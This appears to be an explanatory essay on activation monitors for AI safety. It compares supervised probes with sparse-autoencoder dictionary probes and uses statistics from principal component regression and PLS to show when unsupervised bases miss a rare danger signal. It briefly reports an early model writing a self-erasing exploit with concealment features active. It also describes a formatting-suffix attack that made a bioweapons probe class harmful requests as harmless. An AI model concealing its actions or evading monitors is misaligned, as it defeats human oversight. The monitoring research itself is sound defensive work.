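# General Unsupervised Dictionaries versus Task-Specific Supervised Probes for Safety Monitoring

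## Two ways to build a monitor from a model's activations

A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. An activation monitor is a rule that uses these numbers to raise an alarm, for example when a user wants help with a cyberattack or the model's answer is a lie. For companies that run large models, such a monitor is cheaper than the usual alternative, a second language model that reads everything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a second model about as capable as the first can double the cost of the service. An activation monitor adds only a small calculation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Google now runs such monitors on its Gemini models to catch cyber misuse. The reasoning a model writes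 out before its answer also does not always match the computation behind the answer, and Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give this as a safety reason to examine the model's internals.

Developers can collect and label examples of a particular danger, then train a detector directly on the model's activations. Alternatively, they can first train a separate network to break the activations down into a very large set of recurring features, without targeting any particular danger, and then pick out the features that seem relevant.

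### Activations and directions

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token's activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for it at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers usually pick a middle layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) builds detectors for conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. It compares layers by cross-validation and uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

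An activation is a vector x in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is another vector, w, and the activation's score along it is the dot product w·x, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, so that the score along it rises as the concept becomes more strongly present.

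The evidence for this is decent. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about which city is in which country and recorded the activations at the closing punctuation mark. True and false statements separated visibly along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true by editing its activations mid-computation. But at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. A direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may therefore represent something narrower than truth.

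A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models use such directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Concepts then interfere with each other, because a score along one direction picks up a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

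### From tokens to conversations

A conversation of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 activations at a single layer, and the monitor has to give one verdict. The step that gets from many to one is pooling. The simplest rule keeps the last token only, which is less crude than it sounds: in these models each activation draws on all the tokens before it, so the last one can hold a summary of the whole. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens. Max pooling takes the highest score, so that one alarming sentence is enough. Attention pooling learns a weighting from the training data:

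score = Σⱼ αⱼ (v·xⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j. The vector v scores each token, and a second learned vector, q, sets the weight of each score.

No single rule for combining tokens works best on every task. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention pooling and close variants of the mean, and consistently poor ones from the last token, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on nearly everything in it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), switching from the last token to the maximum made detection worse in all six comparisons. For truthfulness, the share of true–false pairs ranked correctly fell by up to ten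 percentage points. However, that experiment fitted its directions on last tokens, so part of the loss may come from applying them to other tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on very long prompts, so they replaced its weighted average with a hard maximum. The maximum also keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away in a long harmless text.

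If an experiment compares a dictionary with a supervised probe but uses the maximum score over a conversation for one and only the last token's score for the other, the pooling rules may account for part of the difference in results.

### The direct probe

A direct probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, trained with labels on raw activations. Developers put most of their care into the examples. To build a probe for deception, Bajwa and Poesio started from 306 true facts and used each twice, once after an instruction that made the assistant honest and once after one that made it deceptive. They cut the last five words off every fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not, and kept only the activations on the truncated fact, whose wording is identical in both versions. If they had also kept the activations on the instruction, the probe could have scored perfectly by detecting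 the word "deceptive" and been useless anywhere else.

The cheapest detector takes the mean activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean of the negative ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score(x) = θ·x

A difference vector is a model's activations on positive examples minus its activations on negative ones. It needs no optimization, and when the examples are paired, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a difference vector for evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its situation as a test. The positive prompts stated that the situation was a test, and the negative prompts described the same situation without saying so. Anthropic found the resulting probe somewhat noisy.

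Logistic regression looks for its direction by optimization:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p(x) is the estimated probability that the example is positive. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p(x) on positives and −log(1 − p(x)) on negatives, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights.

The two methods give different directions when an unrelated feature varies along a direction that overlaps with the target concept's. Suppose that activations have two entries and that the target concept lies along t = (1, 0), with positives at +t and negatives at −t. Each text is also formal or informal at random, which adds +2f or −2f respectively, where f = (0.6, 0.8). The difference vector points along t, but in that direction an informal positive scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and a formal negative scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the negative scores higher.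 The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to f, so every positive scores 0.8 along it and every negative scores −0.8, regardless of formality.

Logistic regression tilts toward directions of this sort. Marks and Tegmark regard the tilt as a defect for anyone who wants to know where the concept itself lies, and as a help for anyone who only wants to classify more data of the same kind. For that purpose they give a version of the difference vector with the correction built in:

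score(x) = θ·Σ⁻¹x

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together around their class means. This method is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. The qualifier "of the same kind" matters because the tilted direction in the example gives up a fifth of the signal and becomes sensitive to anything that moves the second entry, which the plain difference vector ignores. On new data where formality hardly varies and some other feature moves that entry, the plain difference vector can be the better detector. Experiments on real models have not settled which is better either. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was the better detector for deception and high stakes, but the worse one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

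### The dictionary probe

The other route begins with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, showed on a one-layer model that many of the units so obtained respond to something a person can recognize. An encoder computes how active each unit is, and a decoder adds up the directions of the active units to approximate the original activation:

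fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each unit i is a latent, with an activity fᵢ(x) on every token and a direction dᵢ. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes the average over a large body of ordinary text of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity. Without it, the network could copy its input in countless meaningless ways, because it has far more units than the activation has entries. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match. Neither term uses labels. Principal component regression has the same two-stage structure, first finding the directions along which the inputs vary most and then predicting from them. Partial least squares instead picks directions by their covariance with the outcome.

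Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A probe that uses only the latents has no access to information missing from the reconstruction. Other designs enforce sparsity directly. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 512,000 latents that kept the 64 largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero.

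A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To name a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do so. One latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge; others responded to sycophantic praise, backdoors in code and deception. To check the descriptions of a few latents, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well passages matched them.

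Then comes the detector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a recipe that many others share. They ran labelled examples through the model and the SAE, and computed for every latent

Δᵢ = | mean of fᵢ over the positives − mean of fᵢ over the negatives |

They kept the k latents with the largest Δᵢ, with k at 16 or 128 in most of their experiments, and built a dictionary probe by fitting a logistic regression to those latents, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, followed the same steps with k = 1,024. They noted that because latents differ in scale, the ranking can select a latent with large activities that hardly tells the classes apart over a latent with small activities that separates them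 better. Dividing Δᵢ by each latent's typical activity improves the selection when k is below about 32 and makes little difference above that.

### Choosing latents by labels or by description

In the recipe just given, only the dictionary is unsupervised, though people often use that word for the whole second route. The experimenter uses labels to rank the latents, and the regression uses them to set the latents' weights. Such a probe therefore needs labelled examples of the danger, just as a direct probe does, and it can learn any accidental pattern in those examples.

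In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a dictionary probe to separate harmful from harmless requests about biological weapons. One of the latents it weighted strongly toward "harmless" responded to formatting instructions for academic papers, which mostly accompanied harmless requests in the synthetic training data. The researchers wrote three endings in that style, such as a request for an abstract of a certain length, and attached each to 300 harmful requests. The probe classed nearly all 900 as harmless, and so did a direct probe trained on the same data. Using a dictionary did not prevent this failure, but it let a person read what the latent responded to and guess the attack from it.

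A person can also choose latents by their descriptions, either selecting those that fit the danger or removing irrelevant ones from a finished probe. In principle, this requires no labelled examples of the danger. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, emphasized this distinction in 2025 in a discussion of Google DeepMind's disappointing results with dictionary probes. He argued that experiments that only restrict a probe to a few latents chosen using labels test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, and that they might fail even with a perfect dictionary. A fair test of whether understanding the latents is useful, he said, would have people whitelist and blacklist them. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed occupations from biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without using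 any data that isolated gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well on the same task, which makes the demonstration weaker than it first seemed.

In practice, researchers can combine the two ways of choosing latents. In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues used labels to pick the eight latents with the largest Δᵢ, then had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson at Anthropic, describes a practice that starts from a transcript in which a model does something worrying. Researchers see which important latents are active in it and can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts. This requires one example of the worrying behavior rather than a training set. The Claude Mythos Preview system card gives an example of what inspecting active latents can show. While working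 on an internal coding task, an early version of the model wrote an exploit that would erase itself after use, and latents for strategic manipulation and for concealment were active as it wrote.

A latent's description can also be misleading. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent described as "deception" may respond as readily to a spy novel as to the model's own lies. Without labelled cases of a model deceiving someone, it is hard to tell which of these a latent tracks.

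### Scoring a detector

These experiments repeatedly use the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the formality example, the difference vector orders three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, while the tilted direction has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC depends only on order, it allows comparisons between detectors that score on different scales.

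A deployed monitor, however, must either raise an alarm or not, so its operators set a score threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at such a threshold. For a 1% rate, the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that do. A detector with a high AUC can still have low recall by this measure. For example, a detector that scores 2% of harmless conversations above every dangerous one and ranks all other pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.98, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. Real detectors fail less completely. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor. The share of alarms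 that are genuine also depends on how rare dangerous cases are.

Both numbers hold for the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a detector and the data it processes in use. The difference can be as simple as length. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, while training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Other shifts come from translation, multi-turn conversations, or users who deliberately disguise harmful requests.

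Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help in these difficult conditions, because a general set of recognizable concepts might provide good prior knowledge about which differences between examples matter. But a dictionary learned without reference to the danger might discard the part of the activation needed to detect it.

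## When the directions of greatest variation miss the signal

Statisticians debated this risk in principal component regression (PCR) long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. PCR is simple enough that one can work out exactly when a basis found from the inputs alone leaves out information needed for prediction.

### Many wavelengths, few samples

Many users of PCR work in chemometrics, the use of mathematics and statistics to infer the state of a chemical system from measurements of it. According to Hibbert (2016), in *Vocabulary of concepts and terms in chemometrics (IUPAC Recommendations 2016)*, the chemist Svante Wold first used the word in 1971. A typical task is to estimate how much of a substance a sample contains from the light that it absorbs. An instrument records the absorbance at a hundred or several hundred wavelengths. The chemist also has a few dozen samples whose concentrations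 are already known from a slower laboratory method, and uses them to fit a formula that turns absorbances into a concentration. In IUPAC's *multivariate calibration* entry (IUPAC is the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry), the model is

Xb = c + e

Each row of X holds the readings for one sample, c holds the concentrations, b the coefficients to be found, and e the errors.

Calibration with a single signal works only if that signal responds selectively to the substance of interest. The IUPAC technical report *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration* explains that with many signals, predictions can be valid even when the data are highly unselective. The formula can use the signal at one wavelength to subtract an interfering substance's contribution at another.

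Ordinary least squares, which picks the b with the smallest sum of squared errors, works poorly on such data. If there are more wavelengths than samples, infinitely many coefficient vectors reproduce the known concentrations exactly. Readings at neighboring wavelengths are also almost the same, so a weight of 500 on one and −499 on the next fits about as well as a weight of 1 on either. If the two readings differ slightly more than usual in a new sample, the prediction will be far off. A direct probe trained on a few hundred examples with 4,096 entries each has the same problem. One remedy is the penalty on large weights in logistic regression. Chemometricians often use another: they replace the hundreds of inputs with a few combinations of them.

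### Variance or covariance

PCR and partial least squares (PLS) choose those combinations differently. The calibration software that spectroscopists use today builds partly on both methods, according to Spectroscopy's *From Classical Regression to AI and Beyond* (2025).

PCR starts with principal component analysis. After subtracting the mean from every input, it takes as its first component the direction a₁ of length 1 that maximizes

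Var(a·x)

Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The components aₖ are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue λₖ. The second stage is an ordinary regression of the outcome on the scores zₖ = aₖ·x of the components the user keeps.

If PCR keeps all the components, it gives exactly the same predictions as least squares, because it has only rotated the axes. Any loss therefore comes from dropping components. The variance of the estimated coefficient on component k is σ²/((n − 1)λₖ), where σ² is the variance of the errors and n is the number of samples. If one component has a ten-thousandth of another's variance, the standard error of its coefficient is a hundred times as large. To remove these unstable coefficients, people order the components by variance, without using the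 outcome y, and drop the smallest.

PLS takes as its first direction the w of length 1 that maximizes

Cov(w·x, y)

Let c be the vector of covariances between each input and the outcome. Since Cov(w·x, y) = w·c, the unit vector w that maximizes this covariance is c scaled to length 1. Later directions maximize the same covariance, but their scores must be uncorrelated with all earlier scores. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so a direction can have a high covariance either by tracking the outcome closely or by varying a lot. Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (second edition, 2002) follows the statisticians Stone and Brooks in placing PLS halfway between least squares, which maximizes only correlation, and PCR, which chooses directions only by their variance.

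Two inputs are enough to separate the methods. Let x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, let their correlation be 0.96, and let the outcome be exactly their difference, y = x₁ − x₂. The principal components are

a₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.96 = 1.96

a₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

The first component holds 98% of the total variance of 2 but does not predict y, because Cov(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) = Var(x₁) − Var(x₂) = 0. The second holds the remaining 2% and predicts y without error. An analyst who keeps only the first component therefore loses all of the signal. For PLS, the covariances with the outcome are 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for x₁ and 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 for x₂. The first PLS direction is therefore (1, −1)/√2, so one step is enough to predict y exactly.

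PLS works well here partly because of the choice of outcome. Suppose instead that y = 1.1x₁ − 0.9x₂, the same difference plus a tenth of the sum. The difference still accounts for two-thirds of the variance of y. But the covariances are now 0.236 and 0.156, so the first PLS direction gives x₂ a positive weight although its true coefficient is −0.9. That direction predicts 36% of the variance of y, hardly more than the first principal component's 33%. A second PLS step recovers the rest. In general, c equals the inputs' covariance matrix times the true coefficients, so it weights each part of the signal by how much the inputs vary along it. PLS will find a signal that shows up in the covariances, but it can take several steps if the inputs hardly vary along that signal's direction.

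### Four cases from practice

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to a rule found in textbooks of keeping the components with large variances and rejecting those with small ones. One of his counterexamples, predicting the height of the cloud base at airports, has the same structure as the two-input case. The available measurements include the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the surface air would be saturated with water vapor. The two tend to rise and fall together, so a principal component analysis produces a large component resembling their sum and a small one resembling their difference. Cloud height depends on humidity, which is reflected in the small component.

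Jolliffe tried this on records from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, adding sea-surface temperature as a third input. The last principal component, approximately temperature minus dew point, accounted for only 0.4% of the total variation but was easily the most important predictor of cloud height.

His other three cases came from published work. In a chemical engineering problem with nine inputs, six components mattered for the prediction, among them the eighth, with 0.06% of the variance. In an economic problem with six inputs, the regression needed the fourth and fifth components, which held 0.25% and 0.04%. The last case was a study by Kung and Sharif (1980), who predicted the date on which the Indian summer monsoon begins from ten meteorological variables. Jolliffe's textbook gives the full breakdown:

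| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the inputs (%) | 26 | 22 | 17 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | <1 |
| Share of the variation in onset date explained (%) | 3 | 22 | <1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 20 |

The first seven components hold about 97% of the variation in the inputs but explain less than 40% of the variation in the onset date, while the last three hold under 5% and explain 49%. The explained shares measure how well the regression fits the data used to estimate it, so chance may have inflated some of them. Even so, the second and eighth components are about equally useful in the regression despite a large difference in variance.

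The rule's defenders included Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, whose 1977 textbook argued that small components are unlikely to matter because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe replied that examples of nature being "downright mean" are easy to find. He also found that some of the writers cited in support of the rule had never endorsed it. A 1976 review credited several earlier writers with the advice to delete small components, but one of them, J. N. R. Jeffers, had told readers to check the relation between the outcome and every component, in case a small one mattered. Jolliffe suspected that the best-known worked examples had contributed to the misunderstanding because only large components seemed important in them.

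Four cases picked to make a point cannot show how often PCR fails. Jolliffe thought such cases "rather common in practice". In 1984 Berk reported the opposite experience with six data sets, though in several of them all the inputs and the outcome rose and fell together, which favors the first component. Jones and Artemiou proved in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (2018) that, under certain assumptions, an outcome is more likely to correlate highly with the leading components than with the trailing ones.

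The Cardiff case is more informative than a count of successes and failures because it gives a physical reason for the failure. The outcome depends on the difference between two quantities that usually move together. Some behaviors that a safety monitor looks for may have the same form. A lie, for example, involves a difference between what a model represents as true and the claim it outputs. In ordinary text the two presumably agree most of the time, so the difference between them would vary little.

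### The cost of dropping a component

van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, complained that most arguments against choosing components by variance had been qualitative, and derived the cost of dropping components. Truncation raises the expected sum of squared errors by

(β − β_d)ᵀ XᵀX (β − β_d)

where β holds the true coefficients and β_d is the part of them that lies along the components kept. Per observation, and written out component by component, this is approximately

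Σ λₖγₖ², summed over the components dropped

where γₖ = aₖ·β is the outcome's coefficient on component k. In the first two-input example, dropping the second component costs 0.04 × (√2)² = 0.08, which is the entire variance of y. An analysis of the inputs supplies λₖ and nothing about γₖ. A small λₖ guarantees a small loss only if there is some independent reason to think that the outcome does not depend steeply on that direction.

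Truncation can even fail to stabilize the coefficients, which is its purpose. If a dropped component was important, its signal ends up in the errors and inflates their estimated variance, and the estimated variance of every remaining coefficient grows in proportion. van der Veen shows that the coefficients can have a larger variance than under ordinary least squares. He recommends PLS or ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients by penalizing their squares.

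Ali Hadi and Robert Ling described the extreme case in 1998. In a regression of an outcome on all p principal components, the first p − 1 may contribute nothing while the last, which standard PCR discards, contributes everything. This requires the coefficient vector β to point exactly along the last component, so that γₖ is zero for every other k. The outcome y = x₁ − x₂ meets this condition. Real data will almost never meet it exactly, but the loss changes gradually with the angle between β and the last component. If β points nearly along that component, PCR keeps only the little signal that the larger components carry.

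Jolliffe replied that Hadi and Ling had defined PCR too narrowly, as keeping the first m components. His own definition allows any subset, including one chosen by how well each component predicts the outcome, and their criticism does not apply to it. A dictionary probe that uses labels to rank latents also fits this wider definition. But the full set of principal components reconstructs the inputs exactly, so the right subset can always capture the signal, whereas a sparse dictionary reconstructs them only approximately and may lose some of it.

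Selecting components by how well they predict the outcome can still discard useful low-variance ones. The usual method is a t-test, which compares a component's estimated coefficient with its standard error. Mason and Gunst showed in 1985 that these tests have less power for low-variance components because their coefficients have larger standard errors. A low-variance component that predicts the outcome is therefore more likely to fail the test than a high-variance one with the same coefficient.

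A very large number of inputs makes PCR more tempting, because the need to reduce them is greater. Smith and Artigue (2019), in *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression*, argue that it also magnifies the method's failings. One way this can happen is that extra inputs that vary with the others but are unrelated to the outcome enlarge the leading components, which pushes the component that carries the signal lower in the ranking. Activations have thousands of entries, and most of their variation is unrelated to any particular danger.

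### The difference vector as the first step of PLS

So far the outcome has been a quantity such as a concentration or a date. For a monitor it is a label, 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless, and the first PLS direction then turns out to be familiar. Suppose there are n examples, n₁ of them positive and n₀ negative, with mean activations μ⁺ and μ⁻. The average label is n₁/n. The covariance between activations and labels is proportional to

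Σᵢ (yᵢ − n₁/n) xᵢ

Each positive example enters this sum with weight 1 − n₁/n = n₀/n, so the positives contribute (n₀/n)·n₁μ⁺ altogether. Each negative enters with weight −n₁/n, and the negatives contribute −(n₁/n)·n₀μ⁻. Therefore

Σᵢ (yᵢ − n₁/n) xᵢ = (n₁n₀/n)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The right-hand side is a positive number times the difference vector θ. Since PLS scales its directions to length 1, the first PLS direction is exactly the direction of θ. Boulesteix (2004) proved this in *A note on between-group PCA* for gene-expression data, where a few dozen patients may each have thousands of measurements. Researchers who subtract one mean activation from another are therefore running the first step of PLS.

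In the identity, the number of positives affects the factor n₁n₀/n, which drops out when the direction is scaled to length 1. A training set with ten positives among 100,000 examples therefore gives an estimate of the same direction as a balanced one, although averaging only ten activations makes the estimate of μ⁺ noisy.

The difference vector has the same weakness as a single PLS step. In the earlier example with formal and informal texts, variation in formality spoiled its ranking, and a second PLS step corrects this. Because the space has only two dimensions, two-step PLS gives the same result as a least-squares fit to the labels, whose direction is the tilted one that ignores formality. Linear discriminant analysis makes the same correction directly by using the within-class covariance matrix. Boulesteix notes that the correction changes nothing if activations vary equally in all directions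 within each class. That assumption is strong, but she considers it sensible when there are more inputs than examples, because the estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse.

In *Partial least squares for discrimination* (2003), Barker and Rayens explained formally why partial least squares (PLS) is preferable to principal component analysis when dimensions must be reduced before classification. Liu and Rayens then proved that PLS is superior for two classes in terms of the probability of misclassification, according to *Partial least squares discrimination with heterogeneous covariance structures*. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (PLS-DA is PLS applied to class labels) plots a data set in which the first PLS direction separates the two classes best and the first principal component separates them worst.

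These results depend on having labelled examples of both classes, so they do not help someone who has to build a basis before knowing which danger to look for.

### A rare class adds almost no variance

Unlabelled data can still contain the dangerous class, and one might hope that a large difference between the classes would itself create a direction of high variance. Whether it does depends on how common the class is. Let a share p of all activations be positive. The overall mean lies at μ⁻ + pθ, so the positive mean is (1 − p)θ away from it and the negative mean is −pθ away. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each class gives

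Σ_total = Σ + p(1 − p)²θθᵀ + (1 − p)p²θθᵀ = Σ + p(1 − p)θθᵀ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, as in the discriminant formula, and θθᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of θ, which adds variance only along θ. The amount added is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the class difference.

Suppose activations have variance 1 along θ within each class, and the dangerous class lies 10 standard deviations away from the harmless one. If half the activations are dangerous, the total variance along θ is 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26, and θ will probably stand out. The total variance falls to 1.99 if one activation in 100 is dangerous, and to about 1.01 if one in 10,000 is.

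If both classes are normally distributed, a detector that used the right direction and a threshold midway between the classes would misclassify about three cases in ten million. Yet a ranking by variance would barely distinguish that direction from one that carries no information about danger. An analyst might not be able to measure the increase in variance, because in a sample of 20,000 activations, about two of them dangerous, the random error in an estimated variance of 1 is itself about 0.01.

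Some statistics are more sensitive than variance to a rare and distant class. In the same example, the average fourth power of the score along θ rises from 3 to about 4.06, because the fourth power gives far more weight to extreme values. Jolliffe's textbook describes projection pursuit, a family of methods that search for directions along which the data deviate from a normal distribution, and warns that high-variance components may well miss clusters and outliers. A sparse autoencoder does not simply rank directions by variance, so the calculation for principal components does not determine how the autoencoder treats a rare class.

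In 1983 Chang worked out which principal components separate two classes when the data are a mixture of two normal distributions with the same within-class covariance. As Jolliffe sets out the result, the components come from Σ_total, and the separation that component k provides on its own increases with

sₖ = (aₖ·θ)² / λₖ

The variance λₖ is in the denominator, so for a given distance between the class means, a component with less variance separates the classes better. If the first component is perpendicular to θ, it does not separate them at all.

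For example, two directions could have within-class variances of 50 and 1, with the classes differing by 1 along the first and by 10 along the second. If one in 10,000 examples is again dangerous, the principal components nearly coincide with these directions, and s ≈ 1/50 = 0.02 for the first and s ≈ 100/1.01 ≈ 99 for the second. Keeping only the first component preserves 98% of the variance but reduces the best achievable AUC from almost 1 to 0.54, little better than guessing.

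Chang gave an example in which low-variance components were important for separating the classes. Jolliffe adds one from remote sensing, in which Townshend (1984) used seven spectral bands to distinguish types of land cover. The seventh component was important for the task even though it held less than 0.1% of the variation. Chang also showed that the components' order of importance can change when an analyst rescales the inputs, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. Which directions have high variance therefore depends partly on the units of measurement, which may have no connection with the danger being monitored.

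The formula for Σ_total also helps explain experiments where unsupervised directions do find the signal. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate along the top two principal components. Their statements were short and uniform, with similar numbers of true and false ones, so p(1 − p) was close to its maximum of 0.25 and little else varied. In ordinary text, plain false statements are rarer, so the same difference between true and false would add far less variance, and thousands of other things vary too. Whoever assembled the statements also had to know which ones were false, so labels shaped the data before anyone computed a principal component.

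## Why a basis learned without labels often predicts well

PCR nevertheless predicts well on many data sets. Jones and Artemiou recount that, in simulations and real analyses, the leading components are often the ones that correlate best with the outcome. David Cox questioned the method in 1968 because there is no obvious reason for the leading components to be related to the outcome, and for a long time nobody had a good explanation for why they often are.

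### An outcome with no preferred direction

In 2007, Bing Li conjectured that if the inputs' covariance matrix and a linear relation between inputs and outcome are drawn at random, independently of each other, the first principal component will tend to have the highest correlation with the outcome. *On Principal Components and Regression* (Artemiou and Li, 2009) proved the weaker claim that, of any two components, the one with more variance has a better than even chance of correlating more strongly with the outcome. The proof assumes that each candidate direction is equally likely to become the first component and that the coefficients are independent of the inputs.

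Ni (2011), in *Principal Component Regression Revisited*, found the exact probability under a stronger assumption, namely that the coefficient vector β is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared correlation between the outcome and the score on component k is

λₖγₖ² / Var(y)

where γₖ = aₖ·β is again the coefficient on component k. Component i therefore correlates better than component j whenever |γⱼ|/|γᵢ| is below √(λᵢ/λⱼ). Now treat γᵢ and γⱼ as the coordinates of a point in a plane. If β has no preferred direction, the line from the origin to that point is equally likely to lie at any angle, and the condition holds for a fixed fraction of the angles:

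P(i correlates better than j) = (2/π) arctan √(λᵢ/λⱼ)

For two components with equal variance, the probability is 0.50. It rises to 0.70 for a variance ratio of 4, 0.94 for a ratio of 100, and 0.994 for a ratio of 10,000. The tendency is strong between the top and bottom of a long list of components and weak between neighbors. Jolliffe's counterexamples are consistent with this. The eighth component in the monsoon data had about a ninth of the first one's variance, and by this formula such a component correlates better than the first about one time in five.

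If we again assume that β has no preferred direction, every γₖ² has the same expected value, so the expected value of the signal on component k, λₖγₖ², is proportional to λₖ. A truncated basis that keeps 98% of the variance therefore keeps 98% of the expected signal. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, prove a similar result for data sets in which the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of examples. They show that the signal lost on the training inputs is proportional to the variance of the discarded components.

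The 98% is a ratio of two averages, and outcomes with a strong signal dominate both. For the earlier pair of inputs with correlation 0.96, averaging the share of signal kept over all directions of β with equal weight gives 87.5%. Outcomes close to the small component start with little variance and lose nearly all of it.

A monitor predicts a yes-or-no label, which cannot be an exact linear function of the activations. Artemiou and Li (2013) extended the result to single-index models, where the outcome depends on the inputs through one score β·x, possibly nonlinearly. Logistic regression uses a model of this form. The extension adds a condition on the inputs, which normally distributed inputs satisfy.

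### Random coefficients or a random class difference

Ni's formula requires β to be unrelated to the covariance of the inputs. Either can be random, since Ni also proved the formula for a fixed β and a random covariance matrix with no preferred orientation. A target can therefore be very specific without violating the assumption, which fails only if the target is systematically linked to the directions in which the inputs vary little.

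Green and Romanov analyze a case where such a link arises naturally. The inputs are a long series of readings, each with correlation ψ to the one before, and the outcome depends equally on all of them. If ψ = 0.8, neighboring readings tend to rise and fall together, so the direction that weights all readings equally has about 9 times the variance of a single reading and is among the largest components. If ψ = −0.8, neighboring readings mostly cancel, so the same direction has about a ninth of the variance of a single reading and is among the smallest components. The outcome is the same function of the inputs in both cases. Cloud height at Cardiff is an example of the second case.

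With class labels there is a further difficulty, because β is not the obvious thing to treat as random. The weights of linear discriminant analysis, Σ⁻¹θ, combine the difference vector θ with the covariance of the inputs, so that covariance is already built into β. Suppose that θ, rather than β, is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared correlation between the label and component k is then proportional to (aₖ·θ)²/λₖ, the quantity in Chang's result. The argument about angles goes through with the ratio inverted:

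P(i correlates better than j) = (2/π) arctan √(λⱼ/λᵢ)

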